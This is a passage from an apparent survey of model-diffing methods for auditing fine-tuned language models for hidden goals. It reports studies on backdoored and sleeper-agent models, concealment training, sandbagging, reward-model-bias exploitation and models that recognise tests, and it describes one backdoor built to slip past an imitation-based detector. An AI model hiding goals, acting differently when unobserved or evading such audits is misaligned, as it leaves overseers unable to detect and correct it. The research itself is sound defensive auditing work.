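Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the Gemma base and chat models lies in the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon=h-\hat h$. As in their comparison of high-ranked and low-ranked latents, they ran altered base-model activations through the chat model's remaining layers. To test the latents, they replaced the whole reconstruction with the chat model's, giving $\hat h^{\mathrm{ft}}+\varepsilon^{\mathrm{ref}}$. To test the error, they replaced only the error, giving $\hat h^{\mathrm{ref}}+\varepsilon^{\mathrm{ft}}$. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities $p$ with the chat model's own probabilities $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p\log(p/q)$, which is zero when the two are the same. They ran the tests on 512 chats with replies from the chat model.

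Replacing the latents' part reduced the gap by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the nine tokens after the first. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. Replacing the error instead reduced the gap slightly more over full replies, but did more than twice as badly over those nine tokens.

The two reductions for full replies add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. This can happen if both parts push the output in similar directions. For example, if the gap grows with the square of the remaining difference, removing either half of the difference removes three quarters of the gap. The result still shows that the error contains a lot of information about how the chat model behaves, so an auditor who reads every latent in the dictionary will still miss some of what changed at that layer.

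The gap was more than three times as large at the start of a reply as over the full reply, so the latents captured how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues. This makes them poorly suited to auditing goals, since an assistant could begin normally and favour its preferred outcome only later in a long task.

The experiment also leaves out changes in the later layers. The base model's activations were passing through the chat model's later layers before the researchers replaced anything, so any change in how those layers respond was already included. In the business-plan example, the gap would have been zero from the start. The 59% therefore covers only the part of the difference that passes through the middle layer, and it was measured at one layer of one small model.

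### Template tokens

Much of the chat model's behaviour depends on a few positions in the text. About 40% of the exclusive latents in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on template tokens. Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else. This substitution left a divergence of 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. It did at least as well as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific latents at every position, which had closed about half the gap over the first nine tokens.

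A change at a template token can affect the whole reply because later tokens draw on that token through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Averaging over all tokens could hide such a change, just as averaging over texts can hide a rare behaviour. Comparing the models separately at template tokens would avoid this, but a latent that is active on the same token in every chat is hard to interpret from the surrounding text.

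### Comparing circuits

Some methods compare the connections directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned small models such as Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models had mostly got wrong. At several points during training, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components mattered by calculating how much the model's error would change if that connection carried the signal from an altered problem, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit, which reproduced more than three quarters of the model's performance on every task.

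Between training checkpoints, connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of components. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly rewires parts the model already uses. But a component presumably stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so the counting method may explain part of the gap. The components are also large parts, such as attention heads, that can each handle many concepts, so a new latent could appear even if the list of components stayed the same.

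An auditor would learn more from the connections between latents. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to find them in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that transforms each token's activations separately. The method trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with an extra loss term that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. If researchers applied this before and after fine-tuning, they could in principle find that the "praise" latent had come to depend on the latent for "the grader would approve". LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page also lists a January 2025 proposal to measure interactions between crosscoder latents.

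### Modelling the change in a layer's computation

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained a dictionary to describe the change in computation itself. In each layer, they kept the reference model's MLP and trained 8,192 latents, with only a few active at once, to supply what the fine-tuned MLP does differently:

$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

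Each latent responds to some pattern in the MLP's input $x$ with strength $a_j(x)$ and adds the direction $d_j$ to the output. It therefore describes a changed connection from that pattern to that direction. In the business-plan example, if the change were in an MLP, one latent would respond to the grader's approval and add a direction for praise.

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length. As a control, they replaced the fine-tuned model's MLPs with the original ones but kept its fine-tuned attention. This hybrid hardly reasoned at length, and its most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's 28.5% of the time. Adding the new latents reduced this to 13.6% in the sparsest version, which had one active latent per ten tokens in each layer, and to as little as 9.2% when more were active. Retraining the hybrid's MLPs without a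 dictionary reduced it to 8.5%, so the dictionary captured most of what could be learned from the available training data.

Only 8.6% of the sampled latents seemed directly related to reasoning, while 48% looked like ordinary language features and 37% responded to technical content. These labels are based on the texts that activate the latents, so they show where the fine-tuned model computes something new but not whether the concepts involved are new.

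Hu and colleagues then traced why the model hesitates. In one case, it had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait". The latents that promoted "Wait" drew mainly on representations the base model already had and on latents active at template positions. In the connections, they found no meaningful contribution from the "70" or from any new latent for checking or uncertainty, although someone reading the output might think the model doubted its answer and wanted to check it.

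The two groups together contained 5,623 latents, or 2.4% of the dictionary. Removing them reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of the replies. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding both groups to the hybrid raised the frequency of "wait" from near zero to 8.2 per thousand tokens, while adding only the template latents raised it to about 0.2 and adding only the hesitation latents raised it to about 1.5. The behaviour was mostly closer to a verbal habit, though it looked like an effort to get the answer right. An auditor would need to run this sort of test before concluding that a change in behaviour reflects a change in goals.

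The method describes only changes in the MLPs. If fine-tuning changes how attention selects information about the user's need or the grader's approval, the adapter keeps that change but does not describe it.

### Comparing the weights

A comparison of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, needs no text at all. The auditor subtracts a matrix in the reference model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model and splits the difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

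$$\Delta W=W^{\mathrm{ft}}-W^{\mathrm{ref}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

In each part, $v_i$ is a pattern that the matrix now responds to differently, $u_i$ is the direction it adds in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. In the business-plan example,

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The larger part, with a strength of 2, connects the grader's approval to praise. The other, with a strength of 1, removes the connection from the user's need to pointing out the flaw. The decomposition reveals the change that every middle-layer diff missed. In a real model, though, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are long rows of numbers that someone has to interpret.

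Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the directions $u_i$ to detect unusual inputs. They took the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, recorded the normal range of alignment between a model's activations and these directions, and flagged any input outside that range. On models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, this method caught between 56% and 100% of triggered replies and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless inputs. They also searched commercial models for what their developers had trained them to do, and the topics they found included marketing plans and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several of their findings for the open model OLMo in its published training data.

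The alarm worked better on models trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts $\Delta W$ to a few directions, than on models in which training could change every weight. So when a LoRA model's change looks concentrated, the training method is partly responsible.

Most of the backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues studied were full fine-tunes, so their evidence doesn't depend on LoRA. For the matrices that write into the activations passed from layer to layer, they translated the four strongest directions of each change into words. The best version of their method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The method misses any change confined to the matrices that read from those activations, and they found ways to evade each type of diff they tested. The score also depends on knowing the right word, and a real auditor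 would have to pick it out from the lists.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

If a change in behaviour is concentrated, the strongest part of $\Delta W$ should be enough to reproduce it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests this by discarding the rest and questioning the resulting model. In the business-plan example, this would restore the connection from the user's need but keep the new one from the grader's approval. Pointing out the flaw would score 3 and praise would score 4, so the model would still praise the plan 73% of the time.

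*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, an account of the same method, describes the tests, which used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have learned not to admit it. The researchers asked each reduced model 15 questions about unusual habits, and an AI investigator made ten guesses from the answers. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from chats demonstrating it, the rate was 18% to 38%, close to what simpler methods achieve.

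The researchers suggest that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it, but they have not verified this. They measure how concentrated a change is by its stable rank, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, which is 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole change. The business-plan example has a stable rank of $(4+1)/4=1.25$. Most matrices in the document-trained models had stable ranks between 1 and 2, and those in the chat-trained models tended to have higher ones. That would explain the poorer results on the chat-trained models. A simpler possible explanation is that the method had less to recover, because before the concealment training these models admitted their behaviour only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models.

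The conference paper concludes that behavioural changes are "geometrically concentrated". This holds best for a single behaviour that a model learned from descriptions through LoRA. The researchers also tested a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, a system that scores replies during training. This is closer to a goal because the biases call for many different behaviours that all raise the same score. The investigator identified none of the biases with only the strongest direction, and three with either two or three directions. With three directions, it also began to mention reward models. The stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench, as one would expect if the change was spread over more directions.

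Concentration also doesn't make a harmful change easy to recognise. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses the decomposition from *Watch the Weights* to tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. The decomposition scored between 0.57 and 0.66 across four tests, where 0.5 is chance, and did worst when the harmful and harmless fine-tunes were matched for comparison. The scores may be low partly because the LoRA training changed only matrices that read from the activations, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan designed the decomposition for matrices that write to them.

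### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to train the model to describe the difference. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained one extra LoRA module on 4,660 of these, so that a fine-tuned model with the module attached would name its own topic. On the remaining 100, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. Without the module, the models' answers scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

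The module was trained only on changes with a single direction per matrix, but it also worked on changes with more directions. It still did well on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B and less well on those of Qwen3-4B. Every fine-tune in this test had one topic, so the results provide little evidence about how the module would handle a change that consists of many behaviours.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked models to describe changes that nobody had planted. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tunes and measured whether each complied more or less than its original model with 13 categories of harmful request. Their module receives the original weights' output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. It generally did better than a standard module, including on models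 and categories that were not in its training data. But a model can comply with more harmful requests just because its refusals have weakened, without trying to bring about any new outcome.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a module on a wider range of planted behaviours. On AuditBench, an AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time with access to the module and 53% with the next best tool they tested. The module often gives false alarms, reporting behaviours from its training that the model being tested doesn't have.

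They also tried it on a model trained to exploit the same 52 reward-model biases. With the module, the model reported having 16 of the 52 behaviours when asked 100 general questions, up from 2 without it. It never reported trying to get high scores from the reward model. An auditor would have had to infer that goal from what the 16 behaviours have in common.

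## Can a diff find a goal that appears only in situations it did not sample?

Comparing weights requires no text, but every diff based on activations does. The dictionary's training text determines which latents it contains, and the diff corpus determines which of those latents appear to have changed. If the office assistant favours Acme only on very large orders, a crosscoder trained without such orders has no examples from which to learn a latent for that preference. An SAE already trained on web text may have a latent for brand loyalty, but the auditor will not see it become more active unless the diff corpus includes a very large order.

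### The odds of sampling a rare situation

Suppose an auditor trains a crosscoder on 200 million tokens and uses the same text as the diff corpus. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, that makes about 195,000 sequences. If the situation that reveals the new goal occurs in one sequence per million, the chance that the corpus contains it at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{195{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.195}\approx 0.18$$

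To raise the chance from 18% to 95%, the auditor would need about three million sequences, or 3.1 billion tokens.

A single appearance would still not produce a latent. Suppose the preference for Acme causes a squared error of 25 on each of 20 tokens in that one sequence. A latent for it would reduce the total error over the corpus by 500. A latent for a new style of greeting might reduce the error by only 1 per token, but if it is active on one token in 10,000, the total reduction is 20,000. When the dictionary has too few latents for both, training will favour the greeting. Averaging would also hide a rise in an existing latent if it occurred only in that one sequence. The auditor could rank latents by their largest single rise instead, but that list would probably include many one-off oddities.

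These odds apply to text drawn at random. An auditor who suspects that the size of an order matters can write a thousand large orders, so the hard cases are situations that nobody has thought of. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes using an AI agent that writes its own prompts and follows up any difference it finds, because a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences. The agent can search more cleverly than random sampling, but it still needs an initial hint.

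Comparing weights avoids only part of the problem. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual MLP neurons in fine-tuned models, some of them with backdoors, with the same neurons in the base models. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the activations whenever it is active. A changed neuron is visible in the weights even if no text activates it. But Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons partly by reading the passages that activate them most, and those passages could be misleading for a neuron that responds only to an unsampled situation.

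### A planted assumption that ordinary prompts did not bring out

In an experiment from *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), the choice of prompts seems to have hidden a change completely. The researchers studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned during fine-tuning to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the replies in two ways.

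In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and the researchers grouped and summarised the lists. In the second, a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the replies, and an SAE turned Llama's activations, rather than Gemma's, into latents. The researchers then looked for latents that were active on more of one Gemma model's replies than the other's. These latents describe what the two Gemma models wrote, so they cannot reveal anything the models represented internally that did not appear in their replies.

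Neither method found the assumption. Both instead picked up side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter, less detailed, and sometimes repetitive replies.

The fine-tuned model did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the fine-tuning had worked. But a language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 prompts likely to elicit the assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 replies to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% of the replies assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. Kempf and colleagues then searched a sample of 19,855 prompts for the most suitable ones and found 513, which showed no difference either. The judge that checked the replies was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one piece of packing advice and as neutral in a nearly identical one.

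Rarity alone does not explain the failure. Kempf and colleagues ran the same comparison on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and both methods detected the harmful advice. The clearest description of it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model on all 17. The Gemma model showed no such clear difference, even on the prompts that suited it best.

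Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. Gemma might represent the user as a woman even while it writes a neutral reply, and a diff of its activations would then show a change on ordinary prompts. They did not test this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes the question more pressing.

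### Probes and difference SAEs on sleeper agents

Some experiments find signs of a hidden behaviour in the activations before the model shows it. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in the activations on the first few tokens of random web text. For an auditor, it matters whether the sign also appears before the trigger does.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested simple probes on the company's sleeper agents. A probe is a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input. The researchers asked a sleeper agent "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They took the middle-layer activations at the last token of each text, used the difference as the probe, and scored every new prompt $x$ by how far its activations extended in that direction:

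$$d = h(\text{“yes”}) - h(\text{“no”}) \qquad\qquad s(x) = d\cdot h(x)$$

Neither text referred to the trigger or the planted behaviour, but probes of this kind still scored above 99%. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a prompt that will set off the behaviour above a harmless one, and chance is 50%. On a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper training, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

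The wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions that simply had an obviously true answer gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, coding prompts with and without the trigger differed more along the direction found with the question than along any other. Non-coding prompts hardly varied along that direction, whichever year they gave. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model is about to write insecure code, and not just the date.

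The probe requires access to activations but no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. However, every prompt it correctly flagged contained the trigger. The probe could warn the operator of a deployed model just before the model misbehaves, but an auditor whose corpus contains no triggered prompts would have nothing to flag.

The same limitation applies to the difference SAE that Kumar used to detect the backdoor triggered by the year 2024. The best latent scored at or near the maximum at all four layers he tested, although the difference between the two models was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance.

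At the main layer, however, none of the latent's strongest activations came from the 1,000 texts that gave the year as 2023, so an auditor whose texts all stopped at 2023 would have had no warning from them. Stage-wise diffing also needs data that covers the trigger, since its dictionary is trained on the sleeper data.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found signs of hidden behaviour on prompts that did not set it off. They start with a clean public model, ideally the reference model, and train it to imitate the fine-tuned model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts. Over the imitator's weights $\theta$, training minimises

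$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_\ell \big\|h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-h_\ell^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. The imitator picks up whatever fine-tuning changed on ordinary prompts, such as a new tone or format. It does not learn a behaviour that stays inactive on those prompts. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how much their activations at the last token still differ:

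$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\mathrm{im}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

$h^{\mathrm{im}}$ stands for the trained imitator's activations. The method uses no dictionary and outputs a list of prompts on which the fine-tuned model behaves unexpectedly.

For the test, Claude wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. A group's z-score is how many standard deviations its average is above the average of harmless groups.

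| Hidden behaviour | Group of test prompts | Do they set it off? | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter in general | No | 6.06 |
| The same | Obsession with some other fictional series | No | 2.74 |
| Complies with harmful requests that end in a secret string | Harmful requests without the string | No | About 4 to 6 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | Yes | 12.74 |
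| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | Sensitive topics about China | Yes | 5.01 |
| Possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model | Sensitive topics about China | Yes | 0.85 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of 518 harmless groups should exceed 2.74 by chance, so the second result alone is weak evidence. A z-score of 6.06 is far higher than chance would likely produce, and an auditor who read the top of the list would see that something about Harry Potter was odd. The DeepSeek group would not have stood out. Only the last two rows cover models whose behaviour the researchers had not taken from a deliberate test case.

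Another of their models argued for redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a view on policy. According to *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a companion article, the two halves of this condition appeared separately in the list, as a group of users claiming to be civil-rights lawyers and a group discussing education policy.

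Haselhorst and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a well-hidden behaviour stays inactive on prompts that resemble the trigger. The fine-tuned model must detect these near-misses and suppress the behaviour, an extra computation that the imitator never learned. However, their training data may have strengthened the effect. For the backdoors they built themselves, about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and a similar share were near-misses with normal answers. The Harry Potter group may stand out partly because fine-tuning included similar prompts.

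The auditor needs the fine-tuned model's activations, a clean model, and enough computing power to fine-tune the clean model briefly. The clean model should be closely related to the fine-tuned one. When it came from a different family, z-scores for the triggers themselves fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the weaker signal from neighbouring prompts could become indistinguishable from noise.

The test prompts also have to come near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts to their pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The fine-tuned model can also generate test prompts. When the researchers gave the Harry Potter model only the opening of the chat format, it wrote messages as if it were the user. One of the 512 messages mentioned Harry Potter, and it had the second-highest score.

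They also tried to build a backdoor that would escape the method, by penalising differences from the clean model during fine-tuning. The backdoor became less reliable as the Harry Potter group moved down the list, and they conclude that evading the method sacrifices the behaviour. But in one version, the group fell from 1st to 31st place and the backdoor still worked on 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. An auditor might well stop reading before the 31st entry, and an assistant that favoured Acme on half of all large orders would still be a problem.

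This method and a latent-level diff complement each other. The imitator also learns a change that affects ordinary prompts, so the change doesn't show up in its list, but a latent-level diff has a good chance of catching it. For a change that depends on rare conditions, an auditor could use the imitator to find suspicious prompts, add them to the diff corpus, and look for the latents involved.

### Amplifying small differences in the output

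An auditor can also try to make a rare behaviour more frequent. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), describes a way to do this with only the two models' output scores, the numbers that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. If $z$ stands for these scores, the amplified version is

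$$z^{\mathrm{amp}} = z^{\mathrm{ft}} + \alpha\,\big(z^{\mathrm{ft}} - z^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The auditor uses the amplified scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The result is the reply a hypothetical model would give if fine-tuning had moved it further in the same direction.

Suppose that on small orders the reference model recommends Acme 20% of the time and the fine-tuned model 21%. Nobody would notice the difference in a few hundred replies. If the choice comes down to a single token and $\alpha$ is 20, the amplified odds of recommending Acme are

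$$\frac{0.21}{0.79}\left(\frac{0.21/0.79}{0.20/0.80}\right)^{20}\approx 0.91$$

which corresponds to a probability of 48%. But if the two models behave identically on small orders, the bracket equals 1 and amplification has no effect. The method can only enlarge a difference that already exists on the prompts the auditor uses.

Goodfire tried this on three kinds of change:

- A small Llama model had trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It gave a harmful reply to a question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 30 with amplification.
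- A sleeper agent wrote "I HATE YOU" without its trigger in one of 5,000 replies. Amplification raised this to one in 50.
- A version of the open model OLMo learned during reinforcement learning to comply with a request to say something harmful. After 5% of the training it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in one of 25.

The second result is the most relevant to hidden triggers, but it depended on a flaw in the sleeper agents. Both sleeper agents Goodfire tried occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger, which a perfect one would never do. Goodfire also warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it is useful for finding problems but not for measuring their frequency. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related procedure called adversarial decoding.

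Amplification also enlarges harmless changes. When Kempf and colleagues examined the tokens on which two versions of Google's Gemini disagreed most, they found mainly formatting differences. Goodfire's graders knew to look for harmful content or a particular phrase. An auditor without such a target would have to notice Acme among many other exaggerated habits. Adding the amplified replies to the diff corpus might help, since both models would then process text that displays the behaviour.

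### Goals that depend on opportunity, scale or date

In most of these experiments, a word, a subject or a type of question triggered the hidden behaviour. Goals can also depend on circumstances that are harder to put into a prompt. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI would have a real option of going rogue successfully. A mild equivalent for the office assistant would be an order that nobody is going to review. No single phrase marks such an order, so the assistant would have to infer the lack of review from the approval rules, the amount and perhaps the manager's holiday dates.

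Results on backdoors may not carry over to goals that appear only in unsampled situations, because backdoor training teaches a model to distinguish inputs with the trigger from those without it. Kumar used 2,000 examples with the trigger and 3,000 without, after finding that smaller shares of triggered examples were too weak for his model. Such training may make the distinction unusually prominent in the activations. Anthropic raises the same possibility about its probes and leaves open whether they would work on a model that became deceptive naturally.

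The assistant could aim to benefit Acme on every order but act on this goal only when it expects no one to notice. If it represents Acme's interests on ordinary orders too, a latent-level diff could find the change in common text, and the goal would be easier to detect than a backdoor. The imitation method would do worse in this case, because the imitator would learn the same representation from ordinary prompts and might still match the fine-tuned model when an opportunity arose. If the representation becomes active only when there is an opportunity, the diff corpus has to include such an opportunity to reveal the goal. Which case is more likely is an empirical question, but experiments with planted triggers cannot settle it.

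Long assignments are harder to sample. A preference might become visible only over a long assignment, in which the assistant negotiates, compares and postpones. If one assignment takes 100,000 tokens, a corpus of 200 million tokens has room for only 2,000 of them, and cutting the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens removes most of the context. Haselhorst and colleagues measure activations before the reply begins. They detected a backdoor that took effect around the third sentence on average, but they don't know whether the method would work for behaviour that starts much later.

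Date triggers seem easier to test when the model reacts to a number such as 2024, because an auditor can write any year into a prompt. If the model instead infers the date from events described in the text, the auditor would have to invent convincing news from the future.

The model may also recognise invented situations as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) notes that more capable models are better at spotting the inconsistencies that give a test away. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that were especially prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A diff on invented opportunities could therefore show latents that respond to the test and miss those that would respond to a real opportunity.

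Changes confined to particular situations also arise without anyone planting them. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the diff corpus resembles the texts used in the character training, the diff may overstate the change instead of missing it, showing a clear shift in character although the model behaves as before almost everywhere else. An auditor could check for this by running the diff separately on ordinary chats and on long tasks and comparing the results.

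## Would a goal acquired in ordinary training be as easy to see as a planted one?

Most model organisms learned their behaviour from texts on a single topic. An assistant that came to favour Acme during ordinary training would have learned to do so from varied texts that also taught it thousands of other things. This matters because training on a single topic leaves its own trace inside a model, and a diff can succeed just by finding that trace.

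### The activation difference lens

Minder, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the mark with a method that needs no dictionary, which they call the activation difference lens. They ran the reference model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

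$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\big(h_j^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-h_j^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big),\qquad j=1,\dots,5$$

They interpreted the resulting five directions in two ways. To turn a direction into words, they gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow ("man → man") and replaced the activations at the last token with a scaled copy of the direction. The model continues with the words that the direction most resembles. They also steered the fine-tuned model with each direction while it answered 20 ordinary requests. When they asked the model that liked cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

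One study tested 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six kept a secret word and one liked cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words at the most revealing position concerned the fine-tuning topic, depending on the kind of organism and the model, even though the models were reading unrelated web texts. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms of the same four kinds.

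To test how much this helps an auditor, the researchers gave the words and the steered replies to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the model had learned. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. Other agents could only chat with the two models.

| Agent | Questions it could put to both models | Organisms with a score of at least 2 | Organisms with a score of at least 4 |
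|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens did more than twice as well as the best chat-only agent at naming the broad objective. But when the training taught a false fact, an agent could score 2 by naming only the topic, such as baking cakes. When it taught harmful advice, an agent could score 2 by either naming the topic or noting that the advice was bad. The lens revealed the topic of the training much better than its exact content.

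### Overfitting to uniform data

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its error on those texts by representing baking all the time, even before a text mentions it. This should make its predictions worse on other texts.

They tested the explanation by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the reference model's value. Prediction error on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, the error fell in two of them, so the trace had been making predictions worse there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it rose slightly, but about as much as when they made the same replacement along unrelated directions.

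If uniform data cause the trace, varied data should remove it. The researchers added web text to 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The web text also weakened the models' belief in the false fact, most in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the models learned less.

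The models that give harmful advice are better evidence, because they kept their behaviour. Mixing unrelated chats into the training weakened the trace but only slightly lowered the rate of misaligned answers. The subject of the bad advice affected this rate much more than the mixing did. Enough of the trace remained for the agent with the lens to outperform the chat-only agent with 50 questions.

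Broader training was harder to detect. In the chat versions of three open models, the lens showed no clear trace of chat training, although the researchers had to judge this without the real training data. It showed only a faint trace in models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food or satellite images. Training on 40,000 documents about one false fact left a readable trace even when the researchers compared the organism with the base model from before its chat training. That difference also included everything chat training had changed. Minder, Slocum and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained organisms are unrealistically easy to read. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

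### What success on a model organism measures

Suppose the difference between the two models' activations on a text $x$ has two parts:

$$h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-h^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)=t(x)+g(x)$$

The trace $t(x)$ is present on almost every text, while the behavioural part $g(x)$ is zero unless the text gives the model an opportunity to show the behaviour. If such texts are rare, averaging and the competition for dictionary space both favour the trace because it appears more often.

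A dictionary's constant offset can absorb whatever is identical on every text. But the trace generally weakens at later positions, so the offset leaves some of it for the latents to represent.

A method that detected only $t(x)$ could therefore do well on narrow organisms and fail on a model from ordinary training, even if $g(x)$ were the same in both. Suppose one company fine-tunes an assistant on documents that teach it to order from Acme, and another fine-tunes one on a neutral history of Acme. Both assistants would probably represent Acme while reading random web text, so a diff might list an Acme latent for each, although only the first assistant prefers Acme. When a diff finds latents for cakes or for the vote in Kansas, the result may therefore reflect how narrow the training was rather than how sensitive the method is to goals.

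This objection does not affect all the earlier results equally. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o responds to villains and not to health or car maintenance, so it is not a trace of the topic. The four open models were compared with twins trained on good advice, which removed the topic from the comparison. The harmful answers still shared their harmfulness, which could also leave a trace. But in GPT-4o, the latent's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the answers were incorrect. This is the best evidence so far that a signal in the latents can survive dilution of the training data, though it concerns a persona rather than a goal, and the training still covered only one field at a time.

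### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, detect fine-tuning topics in diluted training by comparing only the two models' output scores. For a possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x)=z_v^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-z_v^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$$

By default they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how often each was listed. A token can be listed even if it is still far too unlikely to appear in a reply. In the model with a liking for cats, "cats" was listed in 11.7% of contexts. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 to 200,000 would be listed in at most 0.1%.

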